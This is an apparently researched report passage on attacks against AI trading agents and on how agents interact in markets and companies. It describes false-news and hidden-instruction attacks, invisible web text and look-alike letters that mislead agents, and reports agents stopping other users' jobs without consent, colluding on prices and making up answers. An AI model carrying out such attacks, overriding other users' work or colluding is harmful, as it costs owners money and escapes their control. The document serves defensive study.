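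The models did better with some real hoaxes, partly because they recognised them. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in 28 per cent of cases when it read the original message, and most of its other answers identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96 per cent. Luna held its shares in nearly all of these cases, as a careful human trader would, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation.

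### Headlines that look normal to people

A false story only has to fool the model, but a person who sees it might raise the alarm. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) therefore tested two changes that people cannot see, in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. One replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so that the software no longer connects the headline with the company's shares. The other adds invisible text about losses and layoffs to the web page, and the model reads this text along with the headline.

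The researchers attacked a single trading system rather than a team of agents. It combined a price forecast with a language model's judgement of the mood of the news, and traded ten large US shares over 14 months from February 2024. In each trial, the researchers altered the headlines about one company on one day. The swapped letters broke the link to the company for 99.1 per cent of headlines, and the hidden text reversed the mood of 65.6 per cent.

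Without an attack, the system returned 19.2 per cent over the 14 months. On average, the swapped letters reduced this return by 3.7 percentage points and the hidden text reduced it by 3.2 points. In the worst case the attack lowered the return by 17.7 points, but in another case it raised the return by 4.6 points. Since the system usually remained profitable, its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

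These results are for FinBERT, a small model specialised in financial text. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, recognised most of the altered names, and the swapped letters changed its return by only 0.5 points on average. Ordinary software can also reverse the letter swaps before the headline reaches the model. The researchers' filter stopped every swap they had used, though an attacker could switch to other characters. Common web-scraping tools, such as Scrapy and BeautifulSoup, do not reverse the swaps by default.

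The researchers surveyed 27 finance professionals, and 24 considered it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a bad trade. The sample was small, and the researchers had contacted the participants themselves. The answers show that these professionals take the threat seriously, but not that such attacks occur.

### A changed decision is not always a loss

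Suppose a team holds $100,000 in shares and a false report makes it sell. If the price falls 3 per cent before the team buys the shares back, the attack has saved the team's owner $3,000. If the team held only cash, a decision to sell has no effect.

Na and colleagues measured this by changing one decision at a time in a simulated $100,000 portfolio and leaving the others unchanged. The table combines attacks in both directions and counts a failed attempt as a change of zero.

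| Attack | Success rate | Average change per attempt | Median change per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher argues for the target | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Fake order to the risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions in posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False news | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Trader reverses its decisions | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The attack on the risk manager succeeded twice as often as the one on the researcher but cost the owner less. The attack on the trader made the owner money on average because of a few lucky days, although a typical successful attack lost $85. Success rate is therefore a poor guide to the financial damage these attacks cause.

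A long campaign can do more harm than a single false report. Without an attack, the voting team beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points. Under a sustained campaign of false news that encouraged buying, this lead fell to 0.3 points. The centralised team's lead fell from 5.4 points to 1.4. But the voting team probably owed its original lead to staying out of a falling market, since it bought only 11 times and sold once in 305 decisions without an attack. The false news led it to buy into that market, so the same campaign might have increased its returns if prices had been rising.

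In a two-month simulation with a single agent, Wang and Saxena found that a campaign of false good news left the average $10,000 account $1,309 better off than without the attack, mostly because shares in the chipmaker Micron happened to rise. The attacker had still decided what the agent bought, so the owner had lost control of the account and taken on risks that nobody chose.

### What backtests leave out

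These financial results come from backtests, which replay a strategy on past prices. Na and colleagues assumed that the team could trade at each day's closing price without paying fees or moving the price. In real trading, a team that an attacker induced to trade often would lose more, because it would pay fees and move prices against itself. The five assets they tested are among the most heavily traded in the world. False news might do more damage to a small crypto token, which has fewer reliable sources to contradict it and whose price moves more with each order.

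Backtests also assume that the attacker has access. The researchers replaced articles after the news service had delivered them, so they did not test whether an outsider could get false stories into 10 per cent of a commercial news feed, which is much harder than posting on Reddit. The simulated market also had no other traders who might react to the same false story.

When Na and colleagues reran a sample of their GPT-4.1 experiments, success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average. A difference of a few points between two structures may therefore be noise, but the gap between the risk manager and the other roles is far too large for that. GPT-4.1 is no longer a current model, and nobody has repeated the full comparison of roles and structures on the latest models.

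### The controls that published designs lack

A team's risk manager is usually a language model too, so false information can mislead it along with the other agents. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic trading systems for other safeguards. None of the papers describing these systems includes a way to halt trading without waiting for a model's answer, which takes more than four minutes in TradingAgents. None describes a system that both records a news item's source and checks the item against a second source.

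Seven of the 15 projects have released their code, and none of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a limit on position size outside the model. In TradingAgents, the model writes the stop-loss in its own report, so a deceived model can also set a bad stop-loss. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its published code contains neither. ContestTrade runs model-written code directly on the owner's computer. The same model reads news and social media, so a planted headline could in principle lead to an attack on that computer.

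The released programs are research prototypes that cannot place real orders, and a company that connected one to a broker could add its own limits. The ratings of the other eight systems are based only on their papers, which may omit existing protections. But developers copy these designs, and TradingAgents alone has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone who uses one with real money has to add the missing limits.

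Better records would show how far a false story travelled. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an attack called AutoRedTrader in which 69 per cent of the fake items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7 per cent changed the trade. An owner who looked only at trades would miss most of the exposure. According to the survey, studies of manipulated inputs control which data an agent could see on a given day, but do not record which items each decision used or where they came from. Without that record, the owner in the Apple example could see that the risk manager had approved the purchase, but not that the whole case for it came from one fake article.

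## Separate agents trading in the same market

A compromised agent in a trading team misleads the others through the reports it sends them, but agents with different owners can affect each other through prices alone. One agent can profit at another's expense, many agents can make a price fall worse by selling together, and rivals can keep their profits high without an agreement. Trading at another's expense is already common on public blockchains, but most of the evidence on agents selling together or colluding comes from simulations.

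### Trading around a predictable order

Many decentralised exchanges hold two assets in a pool and let a formula set the price. In the simplest kind, the product of the two amounts must stay the same after every trade. Suppose a pool that charges no fees holds 1,000 ether and $3,000,000. The product is 3 billion, and ether starts at $3,000. An agent then spends $150,000 on ether. The pool now holds $3,150,000, so its ether must fall to 3,000,000,000 / 3,150,000 = 952.4. The agent receives the other 47.6 ether, at an average price of $3,150.

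An agent's order may wait in public view before a validator includes it in a block. A rival's bot can see the order and get its own purchase into the block first.

| Step | Ether in pool | Dollars in pool | What the trader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000.0 | 3,000,000 | |
| Rival spends $150,000 | 952.4 | 3,150,000 | 47.6 ether |
| Agent spends $150,000 | 909.1 | 3,300,000 | 43.3 ether |
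| Rival sells its 47.6 ether | 956.7 | 3,135,747 | $164,253 |

The rival bot makes about $14,250. The agent ends up with 4.3 ether less than it would have had without the bot, a loss worth about $13,000 at the starting price. Trading ahead of a known order is called front-running, and buying before the order and selling straight after it is called a sandwich attack. The bot doesn't need a language model or a forecast of ether's price, because it profits from the price rise that the agent's purchase causes.

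Small orders are usually safe from attack. The rival pays the pool's 0.05 per cent fee twice, so the agent's purchase has to move the price by about 0.1 per cent before an attack is profitable. In this pool, that takes an order of roughly $1,500.

### Slippage limits and private routes

A slippage limit cancels an order if the trader would receive too little. If the agent sets the limit at 1 per cent below the expected 47.6 ether, the rival can spend only about $15,500 before the order fails, and the rival's profit drops to about $1,570. A tighter limit would reduce that profit further, but ordinary price movements would then cancel more of the agent's orders.

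The agent can also use a private route, which keeps the order out of public view until it is in a block. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) names Flashbots Protect and CoW Swap as services that offer this. A private route does not help if a rival can predict the order. An agent that rebalances at noon every day is easy to predict, and a rival can try to predict an open-source agent's trades by running a copy on the same data. The randomness in a language model's answers makes prediction harder, but a rival needs only a rough idea of the trade, and few trades look profitable at any one time.

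### The CoinAlg Bind

Fábrega and colleagues study "collective investment algorithms", or CoinAlgs, such as Eliza and AIXBT, which trade for a whole community of investors. Their designers have to decide how much of the trading strategy to publish. Anyone who knows an algorithm's next trade can take the investors' money by sandwiching it, which means placing orders just before and after it. Publishing the strategy gives everyone this opportunity, and keeping it secret still leaves it open to insiders.

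The paper formalises this dilemma. It defines an algorithm as private to the extent that its trades differ from what the public could predict, and as unfair if someone who can predict its trades perfectly can extract more money from them than someone with only public information. It proves that an unfair algorithm must be private, which follows almost directly from the definitions, since an insider has no advantage when everyone knows the same things. A private algorithm can still be fair, because some hidden information is of no value to a trader.

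The other half of the proof concerns the cost of publishing. Publishing costs the algorithm nothing on a single trade, because it can set its price limit just above the current price and leave a rival no room for profit. Over many trades, the rival can threaten to push the price past the limit every time, so that no order goes through, unless the algorithm accepts a worse price. In the example pool, with a 1 per cent slippage limit, a purchase of slightly more than $15,500 would block the agent. Carrying out the threat costs the rival money, so it has to bind itself in advance, for instance with a smart contract. Fábrega and colleagues prove that a rival that can do this can force the algorithm to give up part of its profit in every round.

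Publishing the strategy therefore protects investors from insiders but exposes them to outsiders. The theorem does not quantify their potential losses, and it assumes a simplified game with one rival and a fully predictable algorithm.

The researchers estimated the losses by simulating trades on the exchange Uniswap, using its records from June 2024 to July 2025. Their algorithm always knew future prices and sent its orders by a private route. A front-runner reduced its profit in all 3,072 combinations of settings they tried. In one run against a published strategy, sandwich attacks cut the profit by 27.6 per cent. An insider who learned only whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale cut it by 17.8 per cent. A rival that copied each trade one block earlier captured nearly all the profit.

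No real algorithm knows future prices, so these percentages do not measure what investors have lost. Fully transparent CoinAlgs do not yet exist. All seven AI investment projects that the researchers examined kept their strategies private, which makes insiders the more immediate concern. A proposed safeguard lets verified code choose the time or details of each trade at random, so that even an insider cannot predict them. This would help only partly, since a front-runner still made money on average when the simulated algorithm traded at random times.

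### When many agents react alike

Agents can also hurt each other without trying to. If ten agents each sell 10 ether into the example pool, the first receives $29,703 and the last $25,021. The loss is larger when they all sell at once, which is more likely if they run the same model or read the same news. This matters for the whole market because, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, the argument that a market can work efficiently even with naive traders assumes that their errors are independent.

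*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how shared information can lead agents to the same choice. Nine agents, each with one decision left, chose between a resource with room for six jobs and another with room for two. When agents running one of the models all saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger resource in all 24 runs, so six jobs finished and the two places on the smaller resource stayed empty. The agents did not have to influence each other for this to happen, since the average loss was what the researchers would expect from agents choosing independently, each with the same strong preference. But this was not a market, where a worsening price might have pushed some agents elsewhere.

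The evidence on whether separate trading agents act alike is mixed. When Wang and Saxena showed three different models the same false report about a company, all three usually sold, so using different models does not guarantee different reactions. But the six models in Alpha Arena traded very differently despite having the same instructions and data. Even copies of one model may not act alike. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test in which leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50 and 96 per cent of the time.

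The survey also covers experiments by the US Federal Reserve in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their input. The two findings are compatible, because a model that ignores other traders can still follow a source that everyone reads. None of the studies in the survey measured herding among agents in live trading. In April 2026 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee about plans to work with regulators abroad to simulate how AI agents might herd when markets are under stress.

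### Forced sales

Borrowing can turn one agent's sale into a much larger fall in prices. DeFi lending services require borrowers to deposit collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, the smart contract lets someone else repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount. That person often sells it immediately, which lowers the price further and can push another borrower's collateral below the required value.

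Suppose two borrowers have deposited ether with a lending service that takes its price from the example pool.

| Event | Ether sold | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | $3,000 |
| An agent sells | 20 | $2,884 |
| The price is below the first borrower's limit of $2,900 | 30 | $2,721 |
| The price is below the second borrower's limit of $2,750 | 40 | $2,525 |

The agent's own sale lowered the price by 3.9 per cent, but by the end the price had fallen 15.8 per cent. In a real market, the fall would probably be smaller, because other traders would buy the cheap ether and a lending service can average prices from several markets.

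Forced sales do not require AI, and the ledger records those that happen on-chain. Agents could plausibly make them more common if similar models borrowed similar amounts and so reached their limits at similar prices, but the herding simulations described above do not test this. A reported $45 million cascade among crypto agents needs to be checked individually, as do the other reported losses.

### Profiting by holding back

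Traders with the same private information can each earn more if they all trade less on it. Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at $100 is worth $112, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. The table shows the profit each makes when both pay the final price.

| First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $108 | $16 | $16 |
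| 3 | 3 | $106 | $18 | $18 |
| 4.5 | 3 | $107.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

If both buy 4, neither can gain by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. Buying 3 each is the best they can do as a cartel. But each could then gain by buying more, so the restraint lasts only if something stops them from doing so.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs would learn this restraint by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that does not involve a language model. In the main experiments, two programs that knew an asset's true value traded it in a simulated market. The other participants were traders who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored news about the asset's value, and a market maker who set the price.

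Each program kept a score for every order size in every situation it could recognise. A situation consisted of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. After each trade, the program updated one score:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate *α* was 0.01, so a single trade changed a score only slightly. The weight on the future, *ρ*, was 0.95. At first the programs often chose orders at random, but over time they increasingly chose the order with the highest score. Each experiment had 1,000 runs, and a run ended only when both strategies had stayed unchanged for a million periods.

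When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. They were only about 10 per cent higher than competitive traders' profits would be, because even a perfect cartel gains little in this market. Dou and colleagues stress that the programs earned these profits without agreement, communication or intent.

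### Punishment and bad luck

The researchers found two explanations for the high profits. In the market with little random trading, the programs punished each other. The researchers tested this by disturbing the price to make it look as if someone had traded too much. The programs did not react to a small disturbance, but after a larger one both traded aggressively in the next period, less so in the one after, and then returned to restrained trading. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that the programs were using the price to detect and punish excessive trading.

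With heavy random trading, the price was too noisy for this to work, but profits were still high because of a flaw in how the programs learned. When a large order lost a lot of money by chance, the program gave that order a low score and rarely tried it again, so the score stayed too low. Scores that were too high did get corrected, because the program kept repeating orders that had made money by luck until their scores fell to a realistic level. As a result, the programs avoided large orders more than they should have. Each could have earned more by trading more aggressively, but as a group they profited because they all made the same error.

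Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less informative and trading more expensive for others. They would need different remedies, however, because hiding past prices might stop the punishment but would not correct the learning flaw.

### Objections to the simulations

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement. This is a fair objection to the wording, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some economists would not count the learning flaw as collusion. But other traders get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called, and the lack of an agreement makes it hard to prosecute under existing competition law.

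A more serious problem is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods of training to settle. At one trade per second, that is between 231 days and almost 1,600 years. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed an early version of the paper at a workshop, asked whether real traders would train for so long and pointed out that market conditions would change in the meantime. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets, where an experiment takes hours. Simulation shortens the training, but the programs would still have to meet similar rivals and conditions when they began trading real money.

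Newer methods also learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that two programs setting shop prices could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of simulations, the programs had learned to punish a one-period price cut enough to make it unprofitable. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because setting prices for goods is simpler than trading on private information.

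### Do language models collude?

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) put language models into a similar trading market. They argue that high profits alone do not prove collusion, because traders may hold back out of habit. To test for punishment, they copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade differently for one period, and compared how the other trader behaved in the two versions. If the traders had formed a cartel, the other trader should have responded by trading more aggressively.

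No language model in the trading market punished other traders unless the researchers had told it to. In 24 of the tests, the traders could see each other's orders, much as they could on a public blockchain, and none of these tests showed a significant response. The untrained models earned no more than competitive traders would, so they had no cartel profits to protect.

Some models looked collusive only because they did not adjust their orders to the size of the market. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a market with little other trading and 1.37 in one with a lot, though its orders hardly changed. GPT-5.5 scored close to 0 in both. A small model that the researchers trained against copies of itself earned 15 per cent more than competitive traders, about as much as a cartel would. But it had only learned to order an amount equal to the asset's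 value. It never reacted to its rival and traded the same way when alone.

The results were less reassuring in a game where two sellers set prices. GPT-5.2 matched its rival's price cuts but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also trained a small model against a seller that often undercut it, and the model learned to match the cuts. When two copies of the trained model played each other, they usually kept prices high, and in four of nine training runs the matching made a 10 per cent price cut unprofitable. Training a model to deal with a dishonest competitor can therefore produce a weak cartel if two firms use the same model.

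These results do not rule out collusion among trading agents. The researchers forced deviations that lasted only one period, so they could have missed a trader that punishes only persistent deviations. The models they trained were also very small. Their market had no investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues found that programs did not learn to punish deviations unless there were many such investors.

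Communication may matter more for collusion than prices do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* summarises a simulated auction in which language-model sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. The original study, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), found that mixing models did not always reduce collusion among the sellers. Messages do not always lead to a cartel, though. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per period, most messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened or punished those that deviated.

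### Sharing a resource without a price

Separate agents can also do badly when cooperation would help their users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served every user. The agents in each team had to share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The comparison covered 77 scenarios and up to five models.

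In the computing scenarios, four to 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, and the budget was too small to run them all. The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

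As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Direct messages did not help in every setting. In the clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without direct messages and 69.5 per cent with them. Messages may have failed to help partly because the agents could already share information through patient notes.

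None of these scenarios was a market, and the comparison with a single agent does not apply to markets, because a single agent that placed orders for every rival trader would be a cartel. In a market, prices are supposed to determine who gets what, whereas these agents had to work it out themselves.

Simple rules often closed the gap. With stricter booking instructions, the clinic's separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 95.3 per cent of cases, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent without those instructions. In another test, agents placing group orders often checked out before reading a message about what someone wanted. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 respected the request in 73.1 per cent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 per cent of reruns without the block.

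## How companies connect their agents

Most companies that use AI agents have not connected them as closely as these experiments did. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent suppliers about what they were running in mid-2026. Companies often had several agents but rarely built them to work together, except in software development.

Agents mostly did one of two kinds of work. Internal assistants wrote code, did research or organised schedules, and a person or an automated test could check the result. Customer-facing agents did narrow, high-volume jobs, such as extracting information from documents or using a handbook to answer questions. When a customer-facing agent passed a case to another agent, the case usually moved in one direction, and often only one agent was active at a time. Reid and colleagues had yet to see a company deliberately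 connect agents in different departments through a common protocol.

Many agents with broad jobs never get past the experimental stage, partly because of how companies approve new software. A risk assessor normally wants a list of everything a system will do, and nobody can write that list for such an agent.

The consultations are a small and informal source. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for them and don't say how many companies or linked agents they covered. They also name products such as ServiceNow's orchestrator, which coordinates specialised agents across departments. These products seem to contradict the finding, but their availability only shows that companies could build such systems, not that many have.

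### A survey of agents in use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar account from developers. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025, and analyses the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. In the survey, 68 per cent of systems ran for fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and only 8 per cent mainly served other software, a category that includes other agents.

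The 8 per cent figure excludes agents that work together inside a product used by people, so it may understate how often agents interact. More than one model ran in 59 per cent of systems, but this figure is based on 22 answers, and it could overstate interaction because a system with two models may still be a single agent. Some teams sent easy subtasks to a cheaper model, and others kept an old model because an upgrade would have broken their software.

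Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events at the University of California, Berkeley, an industry meetup and social media, and began their interviews with teams they already knew. Some of the researchers work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and companies that sell agent software, including Amazon, Google and SAP, helped fund the study. The results are unflattering to those sellers because they show customers keeping agents under tight control. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as estimates of how common each practice is, and the data are more than a year old.

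The interviewed teams prioritised correct answers over security. They protected their systems mainly with restrictions such as read-only access, which stops an agent from changing anything but not from leaking what it reads. In the survey, 69 per cent of systems retrieved confidential data.

### A router passes a case to a specialist

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, uses a router for customer service. Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, reports that the system handles more than two million conversations a month. A central agent works out what the customer wants and sends the conversation to one of four destinations:

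- A conversational bot answers simple questions.
- A system that searches the bank's public content answers questions about it.
- A fixed process handles regulated matters, such as a fraud dispute.
- A human specialist takes over if the customer seems vulnerable or the subject is sensitive.

Microsoft, which built the system with the bank, calls the central agent an orchestration agent. The agent sends each case to one destination instead of dividing the work, so "router" is a better description.

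When a person takes over, the router passes on the conversation's context, and an AI assistant adds a summary and suggests replies. Reid and colleagues found that routers generally pass on the whole original context, sometimes with a structured form, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

The bank has authority over every part of the system. The router has little authority, because sending a dispute to the fraud process does not decide it. Tarre describes automatic escalation and conversation summaries but does not say whether the bank records why the router chose a destination. Without that record, the bank would struggle to tell a bad routing decision from a bad answer by the specialist.

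According to the bank, customers resolved 84.6 per cent of self-service messaging conversations within that channel in May 2026. The figure doesn't measure how many answers were correct. The bank plans to extend the router beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

Commonwealth Bank also has an agent that looks for new fraud patterns in payment data and generates rules to block them (Commonwealth Bank, *CommBank develops AI agent that spots new fraud and helps build defences*, 2026). Two more help its security staff hunt for threats and gather background on them (iTnews, *CBA builds two AI agents to boost cyber defences*). The bank presented these agents as separate tools, which fits the finding that companies have several agents but seldom connect them.

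At the German bank Commerzbank, a single agent called Ava handles more than 30,000 customer conversations a month. A network of specialised agents for lending, business banking and operations is still only a plan, according to Microsoft's *Commerzbank AG fuels 30,000 monthly conversations with Foundry Agent Service*.

### An orchestrator divides the work

The insurer Allianz launched Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to process claims for food that spoils during a power cut. It covers only claims under 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that handle a claim in the following order:

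1. A planner starts the work, while a cyber agent watches over data security.
2. A coverage agent checks the customer's policy, and a weather agent checks that bad weather struck at the right place and time.
3. A fraud agent looks for signs of a false claim.
4. A payout agent calculates the amount and reports it to the planner.
5. An audit agent summarises the other agents' decisions for a human claims handler, who decides whether to pay.

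The agents pass on the results of their checks, and the claims handler keeps the authority to spend money. The audit agent's summary serves as a record, though one written by a model. If the weather agent confirms the wrong storm and the audit agent repeats the mistake, the handler may have no reason to doubt the result. Allianz does not say whether the handler also sees the evidence behind each check. It says that a newer partnership with the AI company Anthropic is developing systems that log every decision, its rationale and its data source.

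Allianz reports that Nemo reduced processing and settlement time by 80 per cent. The agents need less than five minutes to prepare a claim for human review. Nemo is a deployment in finance of agents designed to work together, so such systems exist outside coding. But it handles only one kind of small claim, and some of its seven "agents", such as the one that looks up the weather, may be little more than single steps in a workflow.

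Allianz says it never automates payout decisions in Nemo. Otera's *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift* describes a more automated system in another part of the group, where agents complete whole processes without human intervention, though staff can trace and override their actions. Otera sells these agents, and its claim is about their independence from people, so it isn't evidence that they interact much with one another.

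Coding tools use orchestrators more freely. An agent such as Claude Code can start several worker agents, give each a part of a programming job and combine the results. The workers can run at the same time, so one may fix a bug while another writes a test. Each works with the access that the developer's settings allow. Automatic tests catch many mistakes, which is one reason agents have spread faster in coding than in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to check the work.

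The finished code does not always show the reasons for a change. Reid and colleagues warn that the reasoning behind a joint task may be scattered across several agents' contexts, with no single complete record.

### Agents meet in shared files

Suppose two colleagues each have an assistant with access to a shared calendar. One assistant moves a meeting to Thursday to suit its user. The other reads the new time, cancels its own user's lunch that day and books a taxi.

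Reid and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's Scout could meet other agents in this way, but they do not report how often it does. Scout is a personal agent that works in the background with its user's chats, email, calendar and contacts. Their clearer example is OpenClaw, the open-source agent on which Microsoft based Scout. Its contributors use Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw itself to write much of its code, so one contributor's agent may build on what another's agent wrote.

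In these cases an agent passes on only what it writes in the file, usually without the instructions or evidence behind it. OpenClaw's maintainers can accept or reject a contribution, and the project's version history records each accepted change. An office calendar usually has no such reviewer, so people with edit access and their assistants can change it without approval. The calendar's history may show whose account was used, but not whether the person or the assistant made the change. It rarely shows which other agents read the new entry and acted on it.

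Interaction through shared files is therefore hard to count. A company could truthfully report that it has no multi-agent systems while its employees' assistants respond to each other's edits every day.

### Agents from different companies use a protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different suppliers describe their abilities and exchange tasks. Google released it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects. A2A differs from the Model Context Protocol in that it connects an agent to another agent, which decides how to do the task.

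1. An agent publishes an "agent card", which lists its skills, its address and how to sign in.
2. Another agent's software reads the card and adds the first agent to the options its model can choose from.
3. The model chooses that agent and sends it a task.
4. The receiving agent does the work with its own tools and returns the result, sometimes with progress reports along the way.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones, with agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is one of the first major apps to connect with Celia and similar assistants. A user can ask the assistant to send a WeChat message or start a call, and the assistant passes the request to WeChat, which carries it out. The foundation says this requires "dual authorization" but does not explain which two parties give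 it or what either company logs. The foundation hosts the protocol, so it has an interest in showing that people use it.

Schifter (2026), an engineer, gives a more detailed account in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. It describes Buzz, an assistant that the cloud data company Eon built to answer questions about a customer's business. Buzz routes questions to about twenty specialists inside the same service. Eon uses A2A to connect Buzz to three kinds of agent outside that service: one that holds credentials for live systems, one that interprets the customer's data, and any agents that customers build themselves.

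A customer's administrator can add an agent by entering its web address and credentials. Buzz then reads the agent's card and can start sending it questions. The agent's own description therefore influences which questions it receives. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, supports signed cards, but like ERC-8004 registrations, these identify the agent but do not verify its skills.

Schifter found that the protocol had no standard place for the identity of the person asking. Without that identity, the receiving agent would answer using its own access rights instead of the person's. Eon put the identity in a field meant for tracking the conversation, so that its data agent can read the catalogue with the user's permissions. This works because Eon controls both agents. A company connecting to an agent it doesn't control could not rely on this workaround.

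The answers also arrived without their sources. An agent might report how many tasks had succeeded last week, and Buzz would repeat the number as fact. Eon therefore attached a record of the database query, the sources, their age and any caveats. Users can open this record and check it. If the record is faulty, the software drops it silently and still shows the answer.

Connecting the agents sometimes caused Buzz's model to make up answers. When a remote agent failed, its error message did not always reach the model, which then answered from whatever information it already had. Eon fixed this by turning every error into text the model could read. Schifter says the made-up answers were among the first problems to reach users, but reports no resulting loss. Despite such problems, Eon would choose A2A again because it can now update each agent separately.

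The Linux Foundation, which promotes the A2A protocol, reports in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) that the number of supporting organisations grew from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year. They include Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell platforms for building agents. The announcement mentions production use in several industries but gives no number of deployments, and an organisation can support the protocol without running any agents on it.

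Cloud Wars, citing Google Cloud, reports that the meat producer Tyson Foods and the distributor Gordon Food Service use A2A to share product data and sales leads. Together with the Huawei and Tencent examples, this suggests that deliberate links between companies are no longer confined to trials, though it does not show that they are common.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the rules that bind the interacting agents. The tier determines what a company can do when something goes wrong.

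| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | What a company can do about another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | A help-desk agent that sends requests to other agents in the same company | Change its permissions or switch it off |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | Contributors' coding agents working on one open-source project | Use the agreement, or ask whoever runs the shared system to act |
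| Open | Nobody governs the whole | A personal assistant dealing with unknown agents on the internet | Refuse to deal with it and limit its own agent |

In the federated tier, the participants can agree on the rules, or a platform can set them. For example, a marketplace might require every agent to identify its owner, and might exclude agents that break the rules. The participants can still have opposing interests, like a buyer and a seller under the same contract.

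Many agents that could operate in this tier still deal mainly with people. Pactum's agents negotiate within set limits with human negotiators at Walmart's suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with mostly human carriers. If the suppliers and carriers start using agents too, these deployments will become multi-agent systems without any change to the original software.

The same can happen to a system that a company thinks it fully controls. All seven of Nemo's agents work for Allianz, but Reid and colleagues list Nemo in the federated tier, where customers who have accepted a company's terms may connect through their own agents. A customer who has not accepted terms, or cannot be trusted to keep to them, would move the interaction into the open tier. The tier therefore depends on the customer, and the company may not know that it is dealing with an agent.

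By this test, most crypto agents that trade on public blockchains belong in the open tier. An agent can trade with another agent whose owner, software and intentions it doesn't know. A sandwich attack breaks none of the blockchain's rules, and no operator can suspend the attacker. Reid and colleagues describe two approaches for open environments. One is to build trust through voluntary standards, which is the aim of registries such as ERC-8004. The other is to give the agent a narrow job and few powers.

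Some agent interactions in crypto fall outside the open tier. If one owner runs a team of trading agents, the agents' dealings with each other are in the singular tier, even though their trades are not. The Agent Commerce Protocol on Virtuals is closer to the federated tier, because buyers and sellers accept common conditions for releasing payment from escrow.

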